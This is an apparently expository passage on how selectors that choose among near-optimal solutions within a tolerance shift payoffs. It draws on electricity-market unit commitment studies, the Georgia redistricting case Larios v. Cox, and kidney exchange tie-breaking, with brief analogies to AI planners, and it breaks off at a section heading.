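In these markets an independent system operator, such as PJM, MISO or ISO New England, runs both the grid and the electricity auction. The day before delivery, each plant's owner submits an offer that lists a price per megawatt-hour (MWh), the cost of starting the plant, the cost of keeping it on, and the plant's physical limits. Many plants cannot run below a minimum output and have to stay on for several hours once started. The operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets demand in each hour of the next day, a problem engineers call unit commitment.

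The on-off decisions make the problem hard. A test case based on PJM in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) has 1,011 plants and 72,792 yes-or-no variables. Operators have a few hours for this and several related calculations, so they run branch and bound until the certified gap falls below a tolerance or the time runs out.

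Eldridge and colleagues give MISO's tolerance as 0.1 per cent. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), by researchers at two US national laboratories and the University of Tennessee, describes gaps of 0.1 and 0.001 per cent as common in practice. Ireland's market operator ran its branch-and-bound program with a looser tolerance of 1 per cent and a time limit of five minutes. According to EirGrid & SONI's *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010), the program reached that tolerance on 105 of 154 trading days and ran out of time on the other 49. With thirty minutes, it reached the tolerance on only about half of those remaining days. None of these figures is an operator's own setting for 2025 or 2026.

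When a time limit ends the search, the schedule can depend on chance conditions. The Irish study notes that the same program may return a different answer if the computer is busier.

The operator first decides which plants will be on or off, then calculates what one more MWh would cost in each hour from the plants that are running. Every plant in the same location receives that price. The price is $60 per MWh if a plant that generates at $60 has spare capacity, but if only a $500 plant has any left, every plant there receives $500. These prices may not cover a plant's start-up cost, so the operator gives a make-whole payment to any plant that would otherwise lose money over the day.

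The schedule therefore affects a plant's payoff by determining whether it runs and what price it and all its competitors receive. Consumers are also a party, because they pay that price. The operator's program is the selector, and it minimises total cost. When demand is fixed, this is the same as maximising an equal-weight sum of everyone's payoffs, so the square-root law for the Nash rule gives no protection.

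### Small differences in cost and large ones in payment

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) were the first to identify the problem, in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*. At the time, operators used Lagrangian relaxation, a method that sets trial prices, lets each plant choose its own best schedule at those prices, and adjusts the schedules until supply meets demand. Johnson and colleagues applied it to 17 plants, using demand data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Small changes in how the program ran produced schedules with almost the same total cost but quite different profits for individual plants. Eldridge and O'Neill (2018), in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*, quote the 1997 paper's estimate that total generator profits varied by up to 6 per cent among equally efficient schedules. Johnson and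 colleagues concluded that operators should not make these decisions centrally.

Branch and bound then replaced the older method in many markets. It usually gets closer to the optimum, and PJM's switch saved about $90m a year in production costs. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, tested whether branch and bound also solved the problem of unequal payoffs. They took 276 plants' offers to ISO New England and ran the solver to the exact optimum, which no operator has time to do. On the way, it found 38 feasible but suboptimal schedules. For each one, they calculated how far every plant's profit per MWh, including make-whole payments, differed from its profit under the optimal schedule. Profit means revenue minus the costs stated in the offer, which may not be the true costs.

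| Schedule, in the order found | Shortfall in total surplus | Shortfall as a share | Average change in profit per MWh | Largest change in profit per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17th | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20th | $6,768 | 0.06% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 34th | $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38th | $0.09 | below 0.000001% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The paper labels its gap column as percentages, but the surplus totals beside it show that the numbers are fractions, so the gaps are a hundred times larger than labeled.

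A smaller gap helped on average, but the improvement was far from steady. The average change was between $0.44 and $0.76 in the first twelve schedules and never above $0.27 after that. The 20th schedule was about twenty times closer to the optimum than the 1st, but its largest change was nearly twice as big. The 34th was $111 short of the optimum on a total of $10.9m, yet it changed the average plant's profit more than the 17th, which was $14,000 short. An operator that tightened its tolerance from 0.13 to 0.06 per cent could have made the payoffs less accurate.

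The previous section's argument for a steady relationship relied on convexity, but decisions to turn plants on or off are not convex. Swapping one plant for another can save only a few dollars and still change which plant sets the price for the whole system.

In their PJM test case, Eldridge and colleagues compared the optimal schedule with one that cost $1,469 more and had nine plants running different hours. Five of those plants gained or lost between $138 and $786 each. But the price in one evening hour rose from $59.42 to $62.58. At the day's average demand of about 76,000 MWh an hour, that increase moves roughly $240,000 from consumers to generators in that hour, although prices fell in some other hours.

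Across 100 schedules for the same day, all within 0.1 per cent of the optimum, total energy payments ranged from $48.2m to $55.9m. That $7.7m difference is about a quarter of the total production cost, while the schedules differed in cost by at most $28,000. The solver's first schedule was already within 0.018 per cent of the optimum, so an operator with MISO's tolerance would normally have stopped there. The 100 schedules are only the ones the solver happened to find, so the full range of payments may be wider.

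Consumers can pay more even when the solver finds a schedule that costs less to produce. EirGrid & SONI ran both solvers on the same 154 days. Branch and bound found the schedule with the lower production cost on 83 per cent of them, but consumers paid more on 57 per cent. In one case the production costs were within 0.008 per cent of each other, but consumers paid 11.34 per cent more under branch and bound.

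### What make-whole payments can do

Sioshansi and colleagues also ran a simpler model of New England that left out the transmission network and buyers' bids. In that model, make-whole payments removed nearly all of the differences in plants' earnings. The solver passed through five near-optimal schedules. Under four of them, every plant earned exactly what it would have at the optimum, and under the fifth, the largest difference was $0.02 per MWh.

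This works because near-optimal schedules mostly include the same cheap plants that run all day. They differ in their use of marginal plants, which barely cover their costs or fail to. A marginal plant that runs at a loss gets a payment that raises its profit to zero, the same profit it would make by staying off, so its owner has no reason to prefer one schedule over the other.

In the full model, which is closer to what an operator solves, the deviations in the table remained even with the same payments. A make-whole payment sets a minimum for a plant's profit, but it doesn't stop a plant from earning more when another plant's schedule raises the price.

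### Whether gains and losses even out over a year

If the selector's errors were independent from day to day, each company's gains and losses would partly cancel, as with the ambulance dispatcher's random errors. Sioshansi and Tignor tested this in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* (2012) by scheduling New England's plants for all of 2005 four times, with tolerances of 1, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0 per cent.

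The tolerance made no difference to the schedules of 105 plants, which either never ran or ran identically each time. For other plants, earnings varied widely. One plant earned $8.1m over the year under the exact optimum, $7.3m with a tolerance of 1 per cent, $13.9m with 0.01 per cent and $9.2m with 0.0001 per cent. Tightening the tolerance from 1 to 0.01 per cent increased both the average and the largest change in annual profit relative to the exact optimum. Tightening it again to 0.0001 per cent cut the largest gain from $5.8m to $1.1m, but the largest loss rose from about $0.8m to $1.1m.

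Some plants gained or lost a little at a time, while others had one very good or bad day. One plant lost $234,000 on 16 September, more than half of its loss for the year, even though it produced almost the same amount of electricity under both schedules. In one hour that day, the price was $502 under the optimal schedule and $60 under the near-optimal one, because different plants were running and a different one set the price.

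Sioshansi and Tignor conclude that the differences do not necessarily cancel out. They point out that a plant running today is more likely to run tomorrow, because restarting it costs money, so one arbitrary choice can affect several days. Eldridge and O'Neill add that the software is deterministic and will tend to repeat its choices on days with similar conditions. Both reasons are plausible, but the data do not show how much of the drift is systematic. Random errors alone would leave some winners and losers after a year, and four simulated one-year runs are too few to distinguish them from systematic drift. The study also reused offers from a single February day, so owners could not adapt their offers.

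Flexible plants had the most variable profits, especially those that run for only a few hours a year to meet peaks in demand. A peaking plant can lose a large part of its annual income if the program schedules a slower plant to start early in its place on one hot day. Sioshansi and Tignor worry that this may deter investors from building flexible plants, which grids need more of as they add wind and solar power. Prices also varied more in Connecticut, where a congested network limited imports.

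Letting consumers respond to prices reduced the problem. When demand was fixed, the hourly energy price, before congestion charges, could differ from its optimal value by as much as $130 per MWh. The spread between the highest and lowest local prices, which congestion causes, could differ by as much as $436. When a 10 per cent price rise cut demand by 1 per cent, the largest differences were $26 and $86.

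### Prices that make the choice of schedule matter less

Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, showed that the size of these transfers depends heavily on how the operator calculates prices. Their example has 15 plants and a single hour:

| Plants | Possible output of each | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap plants | anything from 0 to 25 MWh | $10 |
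| Five block plants | either 0 or 25 MWh | $15 |
| Five expensive plants | anything from 0 to 25 MWh | $25 |

Demand is slightly above 225 MWh. The cheapest solution runs all the cheap plants, which supply 125 MWh, and four of the block plants, which supply 100 MWh. An expensive plant supplies the rest. The total cost is $2,750 whichever block plant stays off, so there are five optimal schedules, and no optimality tolerance, however tight, can rule any of them out.

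Under standard pricing, the price is $25 per MWh because one more MWh would come from an expensive plant. Each block plant that runs makes a profit of $10 on each of its 25 MWh, or $250, and the one left out makes nothing. Switching from one of the five schedules to another therefore moves $250 from one plant to another. Eldridge and colleagues count this as a redistribution of $500 because they add up the sizes of all gains and losses.

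Now suppose the operator keeps the real schedule but calculates the price as if a block plant could run at part of its capacity. One more MWh would then come from the idle block plant, at $15. At that price a block plant makes no profit whether or not it runs, so the operator can choose any of the five schedules without changing anybody's payoff.

This pricing rule sets the price using the same fiction that gave the ceiling of 100 points in the machine-time example. Its ideal version is called convex hull pricing, and practical versions approximate it.

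Exact ties like these may matter less in real markets than the example suggests. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) confirms that identical plants create schedules of identical cost that commercial solvers cannot fully avoid, but it notes that such plants are usually on the same site and share an owner or operator. In that case the $250 stays within one company.

### A limit on the transfers

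Eldridge and colleagues also prove a limit on how much money can move when the price does not depend on the schedule. The argument is simplest for one hour with fixed demand D and price λ.

Consumers pay λD for energy. That money covers the cost of the schedule, C(s), and whatever is left is the plants' total profit, λD − C(s). Each plant also has a maximum profit, the most it could make at price λ if it chose its own output. Call the sum of these maximum profits M. It depends on the price but not on the schedule. A plant's lost opportunity cost is its maximum profit minus its actual profit, so the total for all plants is

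M − (λD − C(s)) = C(s) − L, where L = λD − M.

Lost opportunity costs cannot be negative, so no feasible schedule can cost less than L. L is therefore a dual bound of the kind the verifier uses, except that it is a lower bound on cost rather than an upper bound on a score. The duality gap at that price is C* − L, where C* is the cost of the cheapest schedule.

If the operator paid every plant its full lost opportunity cost, each plant would earn its maximum profit under any schedule, so no owner would care which schedule the operator picked. Only consumers would lose from a suboptimal schedule, because they would bear its extra cost.

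In practice operators pay only part of it. A plant then falls short of its maximum profit by no more than its lost opportunity cost. When the operator moves from the optimal schedule to schedule s, the plant's payoff therefore changes by no more than the sum of its lost opportunity costs under the two schedules. Adding up all the plants gives a limit of (C(s) − L) + (C* − L). The consumers' bill changes only through the side payments, and the same limit applies to it. Total redistribution is therefore at most

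2(C(s) − C*) + 4(C* − L),

or twice the cost gap plus four times the duality gap.

In the 15-plant example, the cost gap is zero. At a price of $25, all five block plants would profit from running, so M is $3,125 and L is $2,500. The duality gap is $250 and the limit is $1,000, twice the amount that can actually move. At $15, L is $2,750, equal to the true cost, so the limit is zero apart from the effect of the tiny extra demand.

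Convex hull pricing chooses the price that makes L as high as possible, which makes the limit as low as possible. It also restores a reliable link between the tolerance and the payoffs, because halving the cost gap halves the first term. The second term changes only if someone finds a tighter approximation. Standard pricing has no such limit because its prices change with the schedule, and a smaller cost gap could come with larger transfers.

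Eldridge and colleagues tested four pricing rules on a 96-plant reference system and on PJM-sized systems with about 1,000 plants. They used 164 schedules for the smaller system and 71 for the larger ones, all within a tolerance of 0.1 per cent.

| Pricing rule | Average redistribution, 96 plants | Average redistribution, about 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1% of total cost | 0.80% |
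| Partial running allowed only for plants in the schedule | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Partial running allowed for all plants, loose approximation | 2.28% | 0.02% |
| Partial running allowed for all plants, tight approximation | 0.12% | 0.01% |

The tight approximation cut redistribution by a factor of about 80 in both groups. The looser approximation in the second row increased it for the smaller system. MISO has adopted a form of convex hull pricing, but it lets plants outside the schedule affect the price only in narrow circumstances, so Eldridge and colleagues consider it closest to that second row.

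### Objections to the remedy

The first obstacle to convex hull pricing was computation. *An Integral Formulation and Convex Hull Pricing for Unit Commitment* (2019) describes the exact price as having been intractable. *An Extended Integral Unit Commitment Formulation and an Iterative Algorithm* (2019) reports two versions of a faster method that between them found the exact price in all eleven test cases, and every run finished within 13 minutes. This objection is therefore weaker than it was, although real markets have complications that make a tight approximation harder, such as plants that can switch between several configurations.

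A more serious problem is that plants may no longer want to follow the schedule. Suppose the operator turns a cheap plant down to make room for a block plant, and the block plant's cost sets the price. The cheap plant could make more money by producing more than instructed. The operator can pay it for the lost profit or penalise it for deviating, but neither option is attractive. In the 100-schedule test, full payment would have entitled more than 40 per cent of plants to compensation. Some of that money could go to plants that never ran, and owners with market power could lower their offers to increase their claims. In an extreme case, a plant with no costs and a minimum output above the whole market's demand could claim more than the market is worth. ISO New England's chief economist warned that owners might respond to penalties by offering the operator less flexibility.

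The new prices also redistribute money. In the 15-plant example, consumers' energy bill falls from $5,625 to $3,375 when the price drops from $25 to $15. Each cheap plant's profit falls from $375 to $125, and the block plants lose all of theirs. The owners no longer gain or lose from the operator's choice of schedule, but they have a large stake in its choice of pricing rule. This is still an improvement in one respect, because the parties can argue about the rule openly and in advance. In the PJM tests the effect was much smaller, and the average energy bill under the tight approximation was almost the same as under standard pricing.

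Some economists would rather take the decision away from the operator. In a self-committed market, owners decide when to run their plants and submit simple prices that have to cover their start-up costs (Jiang and Sioshansi, 2024). Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill (2011) find that this avoids some of the unfairness but loses efficiency, because nobody coordinates the plants. California and Texas started with decentralised designs and later moved to central scheduling.

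The remedy would also work for a shared AI system if the parties can pay each other. The two firms with ten hours of machine time could agree to equally split the total value of the jobs that ran, assuming that a point is worth the same amount of money to both. Plans that gave A 60 or 37 points would then give it 49 or 48.5, so the selector's choice would change A's payoff by half a point instead of 23. The two nations in Critch's example would find this much harder, because they might not agree on what their payoffs were worth in money or might not trust each other to pay.

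### Arbitrary winners and strategic bidders

None of these studies reports an operator choosing a schedule to favour a company. They describe the choice as arbitrary, and *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* calls it random. This is weak evidence that favouritism never happens, because the researchers reran schedules on computers and did not investigate operators. The studies do show that a selector with no preference can move millions of dollars.

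Ireland's market operator came closest to choosing deliberately between schedules. It normally published the older solver's schedule. It ran branch and bound only after certain predefined events, and published that result only if it met preset criteria, mainly about extreme prices. The operator was therefore choosing between schedules partly by their effect on prices, but it had published the policy and it listed every such case in a monthly report. When its study found that branch and bound usually lowered production costs and often raised consumers' bills, the operator recommended consulting market participants before changing anything.

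There is better evidence that owners have a reason to bid strategically. In the 15-plant example with a price of $25, a block plant that bids its true cost has a four in five chance of being picked, so its expected profit is $200. Its owner can instead "self-commit", which means telling the operator that the plant will run regardless. The plant is then certain to make $250 if no other owner does the same, but if all five do, there is too much power, the price falls to $10 and each loses $125.

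Eldridge and colleagues calculate that in equilibrium each owner self-commits with a probability of 83 per cent and expects to make about $72, far less than if they had all bid honestly. About 40 per cent of the time, all five plants run at once, which raises the total cost from $2,750 to $2,875. The paper reports an average cost increase of 1.4 per cent, although its own inputs give about 1.8 per cent. At a price of $15, the owners have no reason to self-commit.

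Self-commitment is common in real markets. Eldridge and colleagues cite about 41 per cent of offers in PJM and 78 per cent of committed plants in MISO, including plants whose owners fix their whole output in advance. Much of this may be innocent, because the operators' software models some types of plant poorly, and nobody has measured how much is strategic. In the best-known case of manipulation, JP Morgan, a bidder, settled for $410m over bids in California that exploited side payments. That scheme did not depend on which near-optimal schedule the operator chose.

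A company that knew it would have earned more under another acceptable schedule could argue that the operator's choice was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which US courts overturn official decisions. In 2018 Eldridge and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet made this argument in legal proceedings. They could not tell whether this was because the claim would be too weak or because companies did not know what they would have earned under the optimal schedule. Operators have already faced similar complaints about cheap renewable plants that the software left out, even though the posted prices would have made them profitable. The owners of those plants could compare the posted price with their own costs, but the owner of a plant that ran and earned less than it might have has no such figure to check.

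## Georgia's legislative districts: a population tolerance used to favour one party

In 2001 the Democrats who controlled Georgia's legislature redrew the state's electoral districts. They believed that the law let a district's population differ from the average by up to 5 per cent for any reason, and they used almost all of that tolerance. A group of Republicans sued, and the people who had drawn the districts explained their choices under oath. The power-market studies, by contrast, found arbitrary winners and no evidence of intent.

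### How 10 per cent came to seem safe

If one district has twice as many people as another, each vote in it counts for half as much. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause requires states to make "an honest and good faith effort" to make their legislative districts as nearly equal in population as is practicable. States may depart from exact equality for a good reason, such as keeping a county in one district.

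Courts compare each district's population with the ideal, which is the state's population divided by the number of seats. The total deviation is the gap between the largest and smallest districts as a percentage of that ideal, so a map whose districts range from 5 per cent under to 5 per cent over has a total deviation of 10 per cent. In 1973 the Supreme Court declined to make states justify total deviations of 8 and 9.9 per cent, and in *Brown v. Thomson* (1983) it classed anything under 10 per cent as minor. The state has to justify larger deviations, but anyone challenging a map with a smaller one has to prove that something is wrong with it.

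Many officials took this to mean that nobody could challenge a map below the threshold. After the 2000 census, 29 of the 47 states in one survey had deviations above 9 per cent. Districts for the US Congress come under a different clause and a stricter rule, under which a state must justify any avoidable deviation, however small.

Grid operators need a tolerance because their computers run out of time, but Georgia's mapping software could have equalised the districts to within one person. The software could also project how each draft district would vote.

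Suppose the drafters of the map for Georgia's 180-seat House put 5 per cent too few people in half of the districts and 5 per cent too many in the rest. The favoured voters, in the smaller districts, then get 90 seats instead of the 85.5 they would get under exact equality, a gain of 4.5. In the 56-seat Senate the gain is 1.4 seats. The gain is proportional to the tolerance, so the square-root law for the Nash rule does not apply here.

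### What the drafters did

In *Larios v. Cox* (2004), a three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia heard four days of evidence. In both the House and Senate maps, district populations ranged from 4.99 per cent below the ideal to 4.99 per cent above it, a total deviation of 9.98 per cent. The smallest Senate district had 138,894 people and the largest 153,489.

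The suburbs around Atlanta had grown much faster than rural south Georgia and the inner city, so districts of equal population would have moved seats to the suburbs. Linda Meggers, the main drafter of the House map, testified that she had "lassoed" all of south Georgia and treated it as one large district. She then worked out how many seats she could draw there with each district no more than 5 per cent below an equal share of the population. The south still lost seven House seats, the fewest she thought possible. Senator Robert Brown, a principal architect of the Senate map, had expected the south to lose three or four Senate seats, and it lost two. Asked about the underpopulated districts in the south, Meggers said that "those folks wanted to minimize their loss of power".

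The other aim was to protect Democrats who already held seats. Individual Democrats negotiated for districts that kept their supporters and took in as few new voters as possible, and Republicans got what was left.

The districts bunched near the limits, as one would expect if the drafters stopped adding people once a district came within the tolerance:

| Deviation from the ideal | House seats | Senate seats | If deviations were spread evenly between −5% and +5% |
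|---|---|---|---|
| More than 4% | 50% | 66% | 20% |
| More than 4.5% | 33% | 55% | 10% |
| More than 4.9% | 11% | 29% | 2% |

The deviations also followed political lines. One of the plaintiffs' experts classified districts by the way they leaned and counted how many were too large and too small:

| Districts | Too many people | Too few people |
|---|---|---|
| House, Republican-leaning | 50 | 13 |
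| House, Democratic-leaning | 22 | 59 |
| Senate, Republican-leaning | 19 | 7 |
| Senate, Democratic-leaning | 8 | 22 |

In the Senate, 41 of the 56 districts fit the pattern of large Republican districts and small Democratic ones. If a coin toss had decided whether each district was too large or too small, at least that many would fit about once in 3,000 tries. In the House, 109 of 144 fit, and at least that many would fit by coin toss less than once in a hundred million tries. The judges did not make this calculation, which is rough because moving a boundary changes the population on both sides.

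These figures cannot separate the drafters' two aims, because the slow-growing areas also tended to vote Democratic. House District 137 comes closer to separating them. It was in the south, where most districts had too few people, and seven of its nine neighbours were 3.11 to 4.94 per cent short. But District 137 was 4.45 per cent over, and the drafters had put two Republican incumbents in it. Regional favouritism would have made the district small, so a partisan motive explains its size much better.

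The drafters had done the same to Republicans across the state. The House map forced 37 of the 74 Republican incumbents to run against another incumbent, but only 9 of the 105 Democrats. The Senate map did this to 10 of 24 Republicans and 2 of 32 Democrats. It put one Republican senator in a Democratic incumbent's district, where she lost, although a district with no incumbent lay within two blocks of her home.

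### The defence and the ruling

Georgia argued that the courts had relaxed the equal-population rule for deviations under 10 per cent. It also argued that protecting a region was like keeping a county whole, which courts accept as a reason for unequal districts.

The district court rejected both arguments. The judges held that staying within the 10 per cent line creates only a presumption that a map is lawful, which a challenger can overcome with evidence that the deviations are arbitrary or discriminatory. The officials may have relied in good faith on bad legal advice, but that did not make the maps lawful. The judges also rejected the comparison with counties. Counties run elections and have their own governments, so drafters who follow county lines avoid confusing voters. South Georgia has no government of its own, and the less populous districts there gave its voters more weight, which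 the Supreme Court had forbidden since *Reynolds*. Drafters can justify a deviation by the need to keep incumbents from running against each other, but only if they protect incumbents consistently, and Georgia's drafters had forced Republican incumbents to run against each other.

The judges then checked whether any accepted reason could explain the deviations, although Georgia had not offered one. The districts were less compact than those of the 1990s. The House map split 80 of the state's 159 counties and the Senate map split 81, compared with 72 and 43 in the earlier maps. Parts of some districts were connected only across water or at a single point. Legislators had seen maps with smaller deviations and rejected them. The judges struck down both maps. They did not decide whether treating 10 per cent as a safe harbour is unlawful in itself, or whether partisan advantage alone could ever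 justify a deviation.

Under the ruling, a tolerance determines who has the burden of proof, but people can still question how the drafters used it. A verifier that accepts every policy within ε without further review gives the selector the safe harbour that Georgia's drafters thought they had.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Cox v. Larios* (2004), affirmed the ruling by eight votes to one without a majority opinion. *Justices Allow Redistricting in Georgia* (Rosenbaum, 2004) reported that the decision seemed to upset a decades-old understanding. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Breyer, wrote that Georgia was asking for a safe harbour in which legislators could draw districts "for any reason whatsoever". Two months earlier, in *Vieth v. Jubelirer*, the justices had failed to agree on a test for partisan gerrymandering, or drawing districts to benefit a political party. Stevens therefore considered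 the equal-population rule the only clear limit left on such abuses. He noted that Republicans had won 55 per cent of the two-party vote for the state Senate in 2002, but Democrats had won 30 of the 56 seats.

Justice Scalia dissented and wanted the Court to hear full argument before deciding. He pointed out that Georgia's officials had carefully kept within the Court's own figure, and that most of the justices had just accepted ordinary politics as a traditional part of drawing districts. He thought that searching for political motives in small population differences would mostly encourage politically motivated lawsuits.

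His worry about consistency had some basis. In New York, Republicans had gained an upstate seat in the state Senate by putting fewer people in each upstate district and more in each New York City district, as Rosenbaum reported. Prisoners of the Census, in *Federal court strikes down Georgia legislative districting plan*, noted that the districts in Queens were all equally oversized, at the legal limit. A spokesperson for the senator in charge had told reporters, "It's legal, what more do you want?" A federal court upheld that map in *Rodriguez v. Pataki*, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision later in 2004.

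### The replacement maps and the congressional map

Georgia's legislature missed the deadline for drawing new maps, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia appointed a special master, Joseph Hatchett, to do it. According to the court's second *Larios v. Cox* opinion, he could not at first look at past election results, party registration or incumbents' addresses. After receiving objections, the judges let him consider incumbents, but only if he treated both sides alike and made the maps no worse in any other respect.

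| | Legislature's maps | Court's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Total deviation, House | 9.98% | 1.95% |
| Total deviation, Senate | 9.98% | 1.93% |
| Average deviation, House | 3.47% | 0.47% |
| Average deviation, Senate | 3.78% | 0.56% |
| Location of small districts | Almost all in south Georgia and inner Atlanta | Scattered at random |

Hatchett's new maps also had districts almost 1 per cent over and under the ideal, but the average deviations show that he had not pushed districts towards the limits as the legislature had. Deviations spread evenly between −1 and +1 per cent would average 0.5 per cent, and his were close to that. The legislature's averaged well above the 2.5 per cent that an even spread between −5 and +5 per cent would give.

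Democrats lost the House at the next election, for the first time since Reconstruction. Gaddie and Bullock (2007), in *From Ashcroft to Larios*, projected from 2002 voting patterns that the new maps would shift the expected majority in ten to thirteen districts. Republicans gained far more than that, and Gaddie and Bullock attribute only about half of the seats that changed hands to the new maps. Gaddie had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs. Even the projected shift is larger than the 4.5 House seats that unequal populations could have transferred directly, so the placement of the district lines probably accounted for much of the effect.

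The plaintiffs had also challenged Georgia's map for the US Congress, whose largest and smallest districts differed by 72 people out of about 630,000. Meggers admitted that she could have drawn a map in one day that was accurate to within one person, with more compact districts and fewer split counties and precincts. Under the stricter rule for Congress, Georgia therefore had to justify the 72-person difference.

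Meggers explained that she had avoided splitting more voting precincts, and had followed major roads when she did split one, so that voters and officials could tell who lived where. District 2, for example, had eight people too many. She found a census block of exactly eight people on its border, but moving it would have taken the boundary off a major road. It would also have unbalanced the population of District 11, and correcting that would have unbalanced District 8. The judges accepted this explanation and upheld the map. Both sides agreed that the 72 people had given neither Democrats nor Republicans an advantage.

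The explanation only covers how the last few people were assigned to each district, after politicians had fixed the general shape of the map. One senator wanted a district for his son and another wanted one for himself. The map also set four of the eight Republican members of Congress against each other, but no Democrats. The judges wrote that legislators' personal interests had dominated the process, but the equal-population rule gave the judges no ground to intervene.

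### What a challenger has to prove now

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller account of the test in *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Comm'n* (2016). An independent commission draws Arizona's legislative districts. It has two Republicans, two Democrats and a fifth member whom the other four choose from a nonpartisan list. Its first map after the 2010 census had a total deviation of 4.07 per cent. The final map had a deviation of 8.8 per cent, and both Republicans voted against it. As in Georgia, almost all the Democratic-leaning districts had too few people and almost all the Republican-leaning ones had too many.

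The Court upheld the map unanimously. When the population deviation is below 10 per cent, a challenger must show it is "more probable than not" that illegitimate aims were the predominant reason for it. Justice Breyer wrote that such challenges would succeed "only rarely, in unusual cases".

Arizona attributed the pattern to the Voting Rights Act, which at the time required it to get federal approval for new maps and barred it from reducing the number of districts in which minority voters could elect the candidates they preferred. The old map had ten such districts, and the commission wanted to be sure of keeping ten, but the Justice Department did not say exactly how it counted them. The commission therefore moved other voters out of some districts to raise the share of minority voters, which left those districts underpopulated. Minority voters in Arizona mostly supported Democrats, so a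 map drawn to comply with the Act would produce much the same pattern as one drawn to help Democrats.

The change to District 8 is harder to explain this way. A commissioner appointed by Democrats first proposed it to make a Republican-leaning district more competitive. The chairwoman, the independent member, supported it only after lawyers and consultants argued that it would help to win federal approval. The commission later concluded that District 8 was not a true minority district. The trial court found that partisanship "played some role", but under the *Harris* test a map drawn with mixed motives survives if the legitimate motive predominates.

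Arizona's explanation is of little use for newer maps, because in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states needed approval. In the Arizona case, the justices assumed for the sake of argument that partisanship is an illegitimate reason for a deviation, but did not decide whether it is.

In *Raleigh Wake Citizens Ass'n v. Wake County Board of Elections* (2016), a federal appeals court applied *Harris* to local districts in North Carolina and struck them down because the state legislature had used deviations below 10 per cent for partisan advantage. Challenges can therefore still succeed, but they need unusually good evidence.

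Challengers must also show that the districts differ in population. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Perry* (2006), opponents of a new congressional map in Texas relied on *Larios* to attack the legislature's motives. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the opponents had not shown that the districts were unequal. Since *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), federal courts have had no power to hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering as such. A legislature that equalises its districts and gains its advantage from their shapes is therefore safe from both kinds of federal claim.

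### Looking for bias inside a tolerance

The evidence in these cases suggests a way to examine any selector that makes many choices within a tolerance:

1. See whether the choices bunch near the limits.
2. See whether the deviations favour the same party each time.
3. Ask the selector for its reasons, and test whether they predict which choices deviate and in which direction.

| Map | Total deviation | Pattern | Neutral explanation | Outcome |
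|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia House and Senate | 9.98% | Favoured Democrats | None | Struck down |
| Arizona legislature | 8.8% | Favoured Democrats | Voting Rights Act | Upheld |
| Georgia congressional | 0.01% | No advantage to either side | Precincts and major roads | Upheld |

Many states came close to 10 per cent, so bunching is weak evidence of bias by itself. A pattern that favours one side is stronger evidence, but Georgia and Arizona both had one, and only the selectors' reasons distinguished them. A reason is most convincing when it implies something that bias would not. For example, if Arizona's account is right, districts with many minority voters should have small populations even where those voters favour Republicans.

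Ashby and Burton could run the same checks on their ambulance dispatcher. They would look for weeks in which Ashby's share is at the 0.55 limit, then see whether accidents or road closures explain the high share. If the parties adopt a policy only once, there is no series of choices to examine, so they would have to compare it with other policies the planner could have proposed.

A careful selector could escape detection by accepting a smaller partisan advantage. If only 34 of Georgia's 56 Senate districts had fitted the partisan pattern, that number would not look unusual in the coin-toss comparison, because chance produces at least that many about 7 per cent of the time. The drafters could also have kept most districts well inside the population limits.

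Much of the proof in Georgia came from the drafters themselves, who spoke freely because they thought the 10 per cent line protected them. Drafters who have read *Larios* know to write down a neutral reason first. Judges can then compare that reason with the rejected drafts, which is why it mattered that Georgia's legislators had turned down more equal maps. If a planner keeps no record of the policies it considered, the parties will have no testimony or drafts to check.

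## Kidney exchange: which patients are chosen when plans are equally good

Georgia's drafters had a motive for using their tolerance, but in kidney exchange, commercial software that nobody has tried to bias often chooses between equally good solutions. The solutions can also tie exactly, so a tighter tolerance cannot remove the choice. Researchers have studied how to replace the software's choice with a lottery, what different lotteries guarantee to each patient, and how long they take to compute.

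### Why many plans tie

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. An exchange programme registers these patient-donor pairs and looks for swaps. In a two-way swap, each donor gives a kidney to the other donor's patient. In a three-way swap, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, in a ring of three. Some programmes also accept altruistic donors, who have no patient of their own and can start a chain of transplants. The operations in a swap are normally simultaneous, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. This is why most programmes allow only two or three pairs per swap.

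The parties here are the patients. A plan is a set of swaps and chains in which nobody gives more than one kidney, and most programmes look for the plan with the most transplants. In *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021) give an example in which three plans tie. One gives kidneys to patients 1, 2 and 3, another to 2, 3 and 4, and the last to 3, 4 and 6. Patient 3 gets a kidney in every plan, but whether patients 1, 2, 4 and 6 get one depends on which plan the programme carries out.

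Kidney exchange programmes usually carry out the first optimal plan that the solver returns. Farnadi and colleagues point out that this plan depends on the order in which the patient-donor pairs were entered and on how the programmers set up the optimisation. In simulated pools of 70 pairs, Demeulemeester and colleagues found that an average of about 30 patients would get a kidney under some optimal plans but not others.

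### The twins who never get a place

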